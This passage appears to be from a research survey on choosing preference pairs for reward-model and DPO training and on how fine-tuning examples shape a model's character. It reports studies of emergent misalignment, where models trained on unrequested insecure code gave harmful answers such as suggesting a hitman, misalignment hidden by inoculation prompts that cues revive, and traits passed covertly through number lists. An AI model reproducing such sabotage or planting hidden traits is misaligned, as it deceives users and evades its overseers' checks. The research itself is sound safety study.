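The BAL-PM method adds a bonus to each pair's individual gain if its prompt is unlike those already chosen. The bonus is larger for prompts that are far from their nearest neighbours in the language model's feature space, and it falls each time a nearby prompt enters the batch. The method can compute all the distances in advance, so each selection only updates some counters. Other methods draw pairs at random, favouring those with higher scores, which also breaks up clusters of similar pairs.

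### Tests on reward models

Melo and colleagues tested their method, BAL-PM, on labels from people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The pool had 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct posts, so the average post appeared in six or seven pairs. Choosing the pairs with the highest individual information gain did no better than choosing at random, and only about 70% of the posts in each batch chosen this way were distinct. BAL-PM selected almost no repeated posts within a batch for most of training, and it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human preferences equally well.

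When the same reward models were tested on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training pool, individual gain did beat random selection, and BAL-PM reduced the number of labels by 68%. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved 31% to 33% of labels on the Reddit data, and individual gain still had no advantage. A larger language model therefore did not solve the problem of redundant pairs. One weakness of BAL-PM is that it can give nonsensical prompts a large bonus if they are scattered across the feature space.

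Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed up to 22,500 pairs from ten replies to each prompt, and used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs. Larger reward models supplied the labels. The researchers then checked how well each trained reward model ranked 500 new replies to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked reply was.

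D-optimal design on the last layer did best, whether or not it took earlier labels into account, and its results varied least across five runs. It outperformed predictive entropy, the largest predicted reward difference, a determinant without the factor p(1 − p), and BatchBALD, which in principle is closer to the exact joint gain. Shen and colleagues suggest that BatchBALD did worse because it has to assume a prior for every layer, while their method fits the earlier layers to the data. A better definition of information can evidently lead to worse choices if it is harder to approximate.

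Smaller batches improved the D-optimal rules, since each choice could use more of the earlier labels. Frequent retraining was practical because the reward model was a small network on precomputed features, and fitting it to 10,000 labels took a few minutes. Comparing replies to different prompts improved all the rules, and predictive entropy improved most. These comparisons also give information about how rewards differ between prompts, which ordinary preference pairs cannot.

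### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues measured the language model trained with the reward model, not just the reward model. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning and compared four procedures on up to 200,000 prompts. They simulated the labels with a separate reward model, which was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

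| Procedure | When training uses new labels | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After collecting all of them | Two samples from the starting model |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 labels, restarting each time | Two samples from the latest model |
| Online | Every 64 labels | Two at random from 16 replies by the current model |
| Information-directed | Every 64 labels | The pair with the highest variance among 16 replies by the current model |

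The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline procedure with 200,000. The measure was how often the simulator preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

The tenfold saving combines several changes. Online training lets the model collect labels on its own improved replies. It also depends on an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every reinforcement signal, without which performance collapsed partway through training. Only the step from the online to the information-directed procedure changes how the pair is chosen. That step also replaces the linear layer that outputs the reward with a larger network, although the researchers found that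 a larger network did not help the other procedures.

The information-directed procedure had the highest win rates, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring large gains. They don't report how much of the tenfold saving in labels comes from exploration alone, but a developer who added information-directed selection to an existing online system should expect less than a tenfold saving.

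Their examples suggest that part of the benefit comes from avoiding pairs of replies that give the same answer. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." Sixteen replies from one model often include several versions of the same answer, so random selection will sometimes pick two of them for labeling.

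### No reliable gain in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little reason to select pairs rather than draw them at random. They trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current model writes the replies and a judge labels them during training. They chose pairs either at random or by keeping the prompts on which the model's replies had the highest entropy and then taking the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on harmlessness prompts for two of the stronger judges, averaged over three runs.

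| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Selection took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. Most of the extra time was spent generating and scoring candidates.

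Selection did help in some runs with weaker judges. When an older reward model, DeBERTa, judged Gemma 2B's replies, training on random pairs reduced Gemma 2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 12 points, while training on selected pairs reduced it by 0.4. The average for random pairs reflects a few runs in which the model broke down completely. Such failures can occur even when the win rate is high. In one case with another judge, Gemma 2B returned an empty reply to all 16 test prompts while its win rate was above 70%.

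### Why the results differ

The selection rule that Oh and colleagues tested does not estimate information gain. Entropy over a model's replies measures how varied those replies might be, so it is high for a request for a poem whatever the labeller's values are, and it tends to be higher when replies are long. The second step then favours pairs in which the model's implicit reward is already much higher for one reply than for the other. If a gap of 4.6 points means that the label is 99% predictable, the label's predictive entropy is only 0.08 bits, and it can't provide more information than that. The negative result is therefore good evidence against this rule but weak evidence against selecting by disagreement between hypotheses.

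A third experiment comes closer to testing that. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 30 open models and used an ensemble to select one pair for each of about 60,000 prompts. A language model labeled the pairs. One selection rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the label probability, a measure similar to the variance that Asghari and colleagues use. The researchers then trained a reward model and a DPO model on each dataset.

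| Rule | Change in benchmark average after DPO | Change in reward model score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS (large sampled reward gap) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (largest plausible reward gap) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

They treat differences of less than 0.008 in the benchmark average and 0.02 in the reward model score as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for DPO and about equal to it for reward modelling. A better measure of uncertainty did not make selection useful for DPO.

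The reason may be that DPO uses each labelled pair both to learn what the labeller prefers and to change the model's behaviour. A pair can be informative for the first purpose but have too little contrast for the second. Asghari and colleagues separate these two uses. They ask for a label on the most uncertain pair, use it to update the reward model, and then train the language model partly on the replies that the reward model scores highest and lowest, including replies to unlabelled prompts. One label can therefore affect many updates. They also tried online training without a reward model but could not make it competitive.

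This explanation fits all three experiments, but nobody has tested it by changing only the training method, and the experiments also differ in model size, reply pools and judges. None of the three used new labels from people. Asghari and colleagues simulate each label from the Bradley-Terry model, so the noise in their labels has the form that their reward model assumes. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60% to 75% between human labellers, and those disagreements may not follow that form. In the one test here with human labels, individual information gain did not beat random selection on the main dataset.

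### Large gaps and small gaps

The two best rules in Melikidze and colleagues' table select pairs of replies that the ensemble predicts will differ greatly in quality. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random pairs. The researchers argue that a large difference gives a cleaner training signal than a comparison between two strong answers. Generating replies with 30 models adds computation, so the method mainly saves annotation.

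Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. From pairs that already have labels, they keep the 10% with the smallest values for the implicit reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. The calculation takes four forward passes per pair. Across four datasets, models trained with DPO on the selected 10% had length-adjusted win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than models trained on a random 10%. They matched or beat models trained on the full dataset in three cases and were almost equal in the fourth. Reward models trained on the selected 10% beat those trained on a random 10% on all four datasets, but beat those trained on the full dataset on only one.

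The method can't reduce the cost of labelling, because it works only once the winning reply has been labelled. It resembles realised information gain more than expected gain, because a small or negative gap means the scoring model gave the actual label a low probability. The 10% may therefore contain unusually many labelling errors.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Melikidze and colleagues select pairs with a large expected difference in quality. Qi and colleagues work with existing datasets, some built by pairing the best-scoring reply with the worst. In those datasets, a small implicit gap may indicate a real difference in quality that the scoring model has not learned to recognise.

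Neither result is strong evidence about values in particular, because most of the benchmarks test mathematics, instruction following or general preference. A rule that favours large gaps also tends to skip close dilemmas, which are often the best evidence of how a labeller weighs honesty against comfort.

### Collecting new preference data

Whether selection is worth the money depends first on the price of a label. Suppose a developer would need to label 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, and selection reduces that number by a third, as BAL-PM did on the Reddit data. At $2 per expert label, selection saves about $6,600, which can pay for a lot of computation. At a tenth of a cent per label from an AI judge, it saves about $3.30, and labeling more pairs at random is simpler.

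The value of selecting by information also depends on the training method. The case for it is strongest when the labels will train a separate reward model, which can generalise from them to many other replies. D-optimal design on the last layer is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute and was stable across the models that Shen and colleagues tried. Zhao and Jun also beat random selection with a rule for predicting winners. For DPO, the evidence suggests that random pairs work better than uncertain ones, and that pairs with a large difference in quality work better than either. To teach a particular value through DPO, a developer can write pairs of replies that differ on that value, as Bhatia and colleagues did with opposite stances on immigration.

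Developers should remove duplicates before trying any of this. Much of the benefit of BAL-PM came from avoiding repeated prompts, which a developer can do without an ensemble. Discarding pairs whose replies mean the same thing is similarly easy. If random selection from the cleaned pool performs as well as a more elaborate rule in a small trial, there is no reason to use the rule. The trial should use the same number of labels for both methods, include several training runs, and count the time spent on selection.

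Random sampling works well for learning about things that come up often. But if only one prompt in 1,000 sets honesty against loyalty, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five such conflicts. The developer then needs to search for these prompts or write more of them, and can use a measure aimed at that conflict, such as EPIG, to choose among the results. Melo and colleagues suggest such prediction-oriented measures as a next step, but none of these experiments tested one on rare value conflicts.

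Even a developer who selects most pairs by estimated information gain should label some at random from the prompts the assistant will face. Random labels sometimes reveal errors that an ensemble can't detect because all its members share them. If the developer keeps the random sample out of training, it also gives an unbiased estimate of how well the reward model predicts preferences on those prompts.

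## Training examples as evidence about a model's character

A preference label is evidence about the person who chose it. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, an SFT example is evidence about the Assistant's traits, even though it has no label, because training on a reply gives more weight to the characters who would have written it.

### The evidence in one reply

For two characters, a and b, and a reply y to a prompt x, the strength of the evidence is the log-likelihood ratio

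log₂ [p(y | x, a) / p(y | x, b)].

A value of 3 bits means that a is eight times as likely as b to write the reply. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of a over b by the ratio inside the brackets, so the bits from different examples add if the replies are independent given the character.

Suppose an observer is considering three possible characters for a coding assistant. In one training example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the reply includes an extra line that erases the user's backups. In another, the user asks for that line to test a recovery tool, and the reply is the same.

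| Character | Prior | Probability of the reply, unrequested | Posterior | Probability of the reply, requested | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Careless | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The unrequested sabotage has a realised gain of 4.1 bits. It provides 9.0 bits of evidence for "malicious" over "conscientious" and 3.3 bits for "malicious" over "careless". The requested version teaches the model to produce exactly the same code but provides no such evidence, because all three characters would write it equally often.

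Before seeing the reply, the observer gave unrequested sabotage a probability of only 0.8%, so the expected information gain from the reply was 0.03 bits.

Harmless replies are evidence for a conscientious character. A malicious character would reply harmlessly half the time, so each harmless reply provides about 1 bit of evidence for "conscientious" over "malicious", and nine of them cancel the evidence from one act of sabotage. A careless character replies harmlessly 95% of the time, so it takes 78 harmless replies to cancel the evidence for "careless" over "conscientious" from the same act.

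### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. In one task, the user wants a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

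The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as suggesting a hitman to someone who was fed up with her husband. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the same team measured only 6% on a set of 48.

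Training on insecure code did not have a similar effect when the user explicitly asked for the code, for example to teach a class. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content of its replies. They also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had not been through post-training. This fits the claim that the characters come from pretraining.

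Studies of the networks' internals support the same conclusion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns of activity in GPT-4o that represent a misaligned persona and control emergent misalignment. One of these patterns is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models. Strengthening a single such feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering these features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal.

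### Inoculation prompting

If the evidence depends on the prompt, a developer can weaken it by changing only the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, then leave it out when they test the model. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained it with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

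Tan and colleagues then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which almost eliminated emergent misalignment. The same instruction worked for a dataset of replies that cheat on their tasks and for one about unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The tastes are harmless, but training on them without the instruction caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes caused none. They suggest that the model treats the odd tastes as a sign of bad intent, and that the instruction provides another explanation for them. Even a conscientious character might write such replies when told to play an evil assistant, so the instruction would bring the likelihood ratio closer to one.

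How well an instruction inoculates depends on its meaning. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them failed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts inoculate better if they elicit the trait more strongly, as one would expect if a stronger prompt brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Tan's team also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, though "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

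Inoculation often hides a trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that short system prompts could bring the misalignment back. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the triggers include prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, benign prompts, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The persona account can explain why similar prompts work, because the training examples showed a character who misbehaves when a prompt calls for it. It less easily explains why prompts with the opposite meaning also work. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly if it puts the network in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

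*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue in its inoculation prompt. Misaligned behaviour often persisted when the prompt was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms. A learner that treated the prompt purely as evidence would behave differently when the prompt was negated, so inoculation probably works partly by tying the behaviour to a cue.

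### Many weak clues

Many weak examples can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the observer initially gives a one-in-a-million chance that the Assistant is a person from the nineteenth century. The training replies include details such as a pocket watch, a steamship, and an old name for a bird. If such a person is twice as likely as a modern assistant to mention each detail, each mention doubles the odds.

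| Examples seen | Probability of the nineteenth-century character |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 25 | 97% |

Twenty examples make the character about as likely as not, because each provides exactly 1 bit of evidence and 2²⁰ is just over a million. Almost all the change in probability comes between the 15th example and the 25th. Someone who tested the model after 10 examples would see nothing unusual, and someone who read the examples one at a time would find each harmless. Twenty copies of the remark about the pocket watch would not have this effect on the observer, because copies are not independent evidence.

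Marks and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar outcome. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said the United States had 38 states.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far models generalise from indirect evidence of a belief. They trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but at most 1.2% of the training replies contained words that named a belief. They then gave each model new situations and asked it to choose among six replies, each expressing a different belief. On kinds of question that were not in the training data, such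 as how the character copes or explains events, the models chose the reply expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than the 16.7% expected by chance.

The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions they had previously answered correctly, models that had learned the "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models that had learned the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues also trained only on the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to infer. The shift was then 4.3 points smaller but spread to other kinds of question in the same proportion, so subtle clues taught much the same belief as obvious ones.

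### Which kinds of text carry most evidence

If the persona account is right, text should have the most effect when it is evidence about the Assistant rather than someone else. Wu's team presented the same sentences to Llama 3.1 8B in four ways.

| Presentation | Shift towards the trained belief (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 |
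| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 |

The order was the same in two other models, although all four versions improved the models' predictions of similar text by about the same amount. The thought record is in the first person but had less effect than another person's thoughts, so the advantage of the model's own replies does not come from the word "I". The results for Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, fit less well. Within each presentation, the models' judgements about Jordan changed about as much as their judgements about themselves, whereas an update about the Assistant alone would have left the judgements about Jordan unchanged.

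Vetter and colleagues found a larger difference between formats. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did. The persona account can explain this, since a hostile essay is evidence about its author and a hostile reply is evidence about the Assistant.

Documents can still be effective if they describe the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 invented reports and policy papers, using a template which asserted that helpful, honest and harmless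 AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content.

The documents contained 5.12 million tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so that comparison does not show that explanations carry more evidence per word than demonstrations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

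An example's wording also affects what a model learns from it. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of short passages about animals. The two passages in each pair differed in a single feature. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another copy on 100 without it. The table shows how much more the first copy favoured pro-welfare answers than the second did, measured by the difference in log-probability per token.

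| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |

A likelihood ratio would explain much of this pattern. A writer who calls it cruel to leave an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft probably cares about animals, while almost anyone could describe the sound of its claws on the metal. However, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of 50 questions before training, and most training sets weakened this preference in the smaller model, so assertive passages often did more to preserve a value than to teach one.

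Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared ways of describing a character who is cautious with resources. They trained four models to respond as if the description were in their prompts. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four than decision procedures, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The choice of model and the amount of training mattered more than the type of description. Two Gemma models came close to the behaviour of their prompted versions, while two Qwen models improved much less.

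These results suggest teaching honesty with examples in which the Assistant itself declines to mislead someone and plainly says that misleading them would be wrong. However, none of the studies tested honesty, and most used small training sets.

### Gradient descent and Bayes's rule

Gradient descent raises the probability of the training text, but the resulting model need not match a Bayesian posterior. Training on an example twice changes the network twice, although a second reading gives an observer no new evidence. How much the model changes also depends on the learning rate, which has no counterpart in the likelihood ratio.

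The insecure-code results show how large the gap can be. In the worked example, a second unrequested act of sabotage would raise the probability of "malicious" to 96%. Betley and colleagues trained their model on 6,000 examples, yet only 20% of its answers to their selected questions were misaligned. If that rate were the probability of "malicious", and each example provided 9 bits, the network would have used less than one ten-thousandth of the evidence. The true gap is probably smaller, because the coding tasks are similar and even a malicious character would not answer every question badly.

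Marks and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that fine-tuning only reweights existing characters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user posed a probability puzzle or asked for help poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the puzzle's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained network usually gave each side about 50%. Text prediction alone would not explain why the coin favours the outcome the Assistant prefers.

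*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to simulate characters. Fine-tuned models seemed to play a range of personas in a cruder, more binary way. Reweighting would change the model's default character but leave its ability to play others intact.

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the persona account, in which evidence predicts only the direction of a change and which of two examples will cause more of it. If a network used only a small, constant fraction of the evidence available to an observer, the examples that gave the observer more evidence would still change the network more. The results on requested code and inoculation prompts support this weaker version, but they don't show that 4 bits of evidence change a model twice as much as 2 bits.

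### The unknown prior

The prior over characters is unknown, so the account can also be made to fit almost any result. Suppose careless and malicious programmers each write insecure code with probability 0.5. After one example, the observer assigns 77% to "careless" and 19% to "malicious", and with further examples these probabilities approach 80% and 20%. With these numbers, training on insecure code should mostly produce an incompetent assistant. If emergent misalignment had never appeared, a supporter of the account could have used these numbers to explain why.

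A developer can roughly estimate the likelihoods by describing each character in a system prompt, measuring the probability of the training reply under each description, and taking the ratio. The estimate depends on how well the model plays the characters, and it does not give their prior probabilities. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account also does not predict how coherent the resulting persona will be.

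Predictions made in advance are a better defence. Wu and colleagues based their predictions on the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that people's beliefs about themselves shape how they react, explain events and decide whether to try. They predicted the increase in "I don't know" answers before testing for it, and found it in all five sets of trained models. The theory was less accurate about neighbouring beliefs. Training on "unlovable" raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points but choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5.

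### Traits passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is harder to explain by asking what kind of character would write a reply. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal, although a person would find nothing about cats in the training data.

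However, a likelihood ratio does not require the text to mean anything. If the instruction about cats slightly changes the probabilities of the teacher's digits, then the digits are evidence about the instruction. If each token provides an average of 0.001 bits for "loves cats" over "no favourite", then 10,000 lists of 30 tokens provide 300 bits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the effect disappears if training ignores the tokens on which the teacher and student would make different predictions. This fits the explanation above, because those tokens are the most likely to carry such evidence.

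But their own experiments show that the same evidence can have very different effects. LoRA freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. In the open models that Nief and colleagues studied, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and vanished when they trained all the parameters. A Bayesian observer would draw the same conclusion from the numbers in every case.

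The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, Qwen mentioned them in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Earlier researchers found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the conclusion may not extend to those models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

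Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on numbers generated by a model told to be evil. GPT-4o became misaligned, especially when questions had the same format as the training data. Those numbers often had dark associations, such as 666 and 911, so a reader could have found some evidence of character in them. Reading the data would not reveal evidence like the cat-lover's digits, so a developer would need to compute likelihoods with the network itself to catch it.

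### A rival explanation

Nadaf compares the evidence account with one called accumulation. Under accumulation, training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and misalignment spreads because some of those parameters also affect other behaviour. Accumulation therefore predicts a weaker effect when a developer divides a fixed amount of bad data among several subjects. The evidence account predicts a stronger one, because ignorance of medicine could explain bad medical advice but not bad advice about money and sport as well.

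Nadaf tested these ideas on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf first found the directions in which the model's internal activity differed when the same text came from a reckless speaker rather than a cautious one. Blocking these directions during training on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. This supports the idea that the spread of misalignment depends on a representation of character that existed before fine-tuning. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice, so its effect may not have been limited to the spread.

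The test of intent had a weaker result. The first training step on unexplained insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code in an educational setting. The difference was about 7% of the push common to both. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the unexplained version. This later result is the reverse of what the evidence account predicts and of what Betley and colleagues found in larger models.

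Dividing the bad data among four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Combining four separately trained models raised it by 116, and an equally varied set of harmless data raised it by 115. The larger increase from the divided bad data favours the evidence account, but the comparison with the combined models reverses if the measure also includes changes in the probability of aligned answers. When the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

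## Measuring an example's information after training

The evidence in a reply depends on which characters an observer considers, and a network may use only a small part of that evidence. After training, a developer can do without the observer and compare the trained network with the one that training would have produced without a given example. The comparison can cover all their weights, their replies in general, or a single behaviour, and this choice can change which examples rank highest.

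### Information in the weights

Training usually involves chance. The order of the examples, for instance, depends on a random seed, so the same data can lead to many different sets of final weights. Let p(w | S) be the probability of ending up with the weights w after training on the dataset S. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, hold every example fixed except one, z, and measure how much the final weights reveal about it:

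D(p(w | S) ‖ r(w)).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and r(w) is the distribution of final weights averaged over all the examples that could have been used in place of z. If the choice of example barely affects the final weights, the divergence is close to zero.

Computing r would mean training again and again with different replacements. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore compare p(w | S) with the result of leaving z out:

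SI(z) = D(p(w | S) ‖ p(w | S without z)).

They call this quantity sample information and present it as an upper bound on the exact one. The 2021 paper states the bound for each individual example. Harutyunyan's 2023 doctoral thesis, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, states it only as an average over the examples that might fill that example's place, which is all the argument supports. On average, sample information exceeds the exact quantity by the divergence of r from the leave-one-out distribution, which can't be negative. For a single example, either quantity can be larger. The bound can also be loose. In a toy problem with 80 data points and a linear model, one point had an exact value of about 1.3 and sample information of about 3.0.

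Sample information is infinite for most real models. A developer normally trains once with a fixed seed, so each dataset leads to exactly one set of weights. The distribution p(w | S) then puts all its probability on a point where the leave-one-out distribution puts none, so the logarithm of their ratio is infinite. Sample information therefore can't distinguish an example that changes one weight in the tenth decimal place from one that changes the model's whole character.

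One remedy is to assume that training adds random noise at every step, but developers don't train their best models that way. Harutyunyan and colleagues leave training alone and add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the finished weights. Let Δ be the weights with z minus the weights without it. The noise turns two points into two clouds of the same shape, with centres Δ apart. At a distance ξ from the centre of the first cloud, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

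½(ξ + Δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ξ + Δ) − ½ξᵀΣ⁻¹ξ = ξᵀΣ⁻¹Δ + ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

The noise ξ averages to zero, so only the last term remains in the average:

SI(z) = ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. If the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, an example that moves the weights by two standard deviations has 2 nats of sample information, or 2.9 bits.

Sample information is thus a squared distance between two sets of weights, measured in units set by the noise. Halving the noise's standard deviation quadruples every score, and changing how the noise is distributed across directions can also change the ranking. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest using the noise that stochastic gradient descent would produce around the final weights, which is larger when the learning rate is high or the batches are small. Even then, a score of 3 bits is meaningful only relative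 to that noise, so it isn't comparable with the 0.53 bits that the novel pair's label gives about a labeller.

### From weights to replies

Two networks can have quite different weights and still behave alike. The functional version of sample information adds the noise to the network's outputs instead. If f(x) is the output for a test input x, and the noise has standard deviation s, the score is

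1/(2s²) × the average over x of |f_with(x) − f_without(x)|².

When the change is small, this is approximately ΔᵀFΔ/(2s²), where F is the Fisher information of the outputs. A change in a direction that doesn't affect the outputs adds nothing to this quantity.

A model's values show in its choices, so the functional version is a better measure of an example's effect on them. Language models don't need the added noise, because they already give each reply a probability. Suppose an assistant declines to write a misleading job reference 90% of the time and would have declined 80% of the time without a certain example. The divergence between the models trained with and without the example is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2), or 0.05 bits on that request. The average divergence depends on the test prompts. If they are mostly ordinary requests, an example that changes the layout of every answer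 can easily score higher than one that changes how the assistant responds to requests for misleading references.

Retraining a network for every example usually takes too much computation. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead approximate the network near its starting weights with one that is linear in those weights. With a squared-error loss, a formula gives the result of training this approximation. Updating the formula to leave out any one example takes little computation, so the scores require no training.

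The estimates were checked on image classifiers trained on 1,000 images, by leaving images out and retraining. For a pretrained ResNet-50 that separated cats from dogs, the estimated changes in prediction had a correlation of 0.90 with the real ones. Influence functions, an older method, reached 0.72 and took about 30 times as long. With strong regularisation, both correlations fell to about 0.5. For a small convolutional network trained from scratch, the estimates, which rely on a linear approximation, had a correlation of only 0.03, compared with 0.65 for influence functions. The approximation works only if the weights stay near their starting values, which is more likely in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

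The highest-scoring images were unusual. Mislabelled images scored well above correctly labelled ones on average. When the class "pets" contained 4,000 dogs and only 200 cats, the cats scored higher. Most images scored low, probably because the network could learn the same thing from many others. The same may well be true of a preference dataset, where a misclick would score high and one of many plain examples of honesty would score low.

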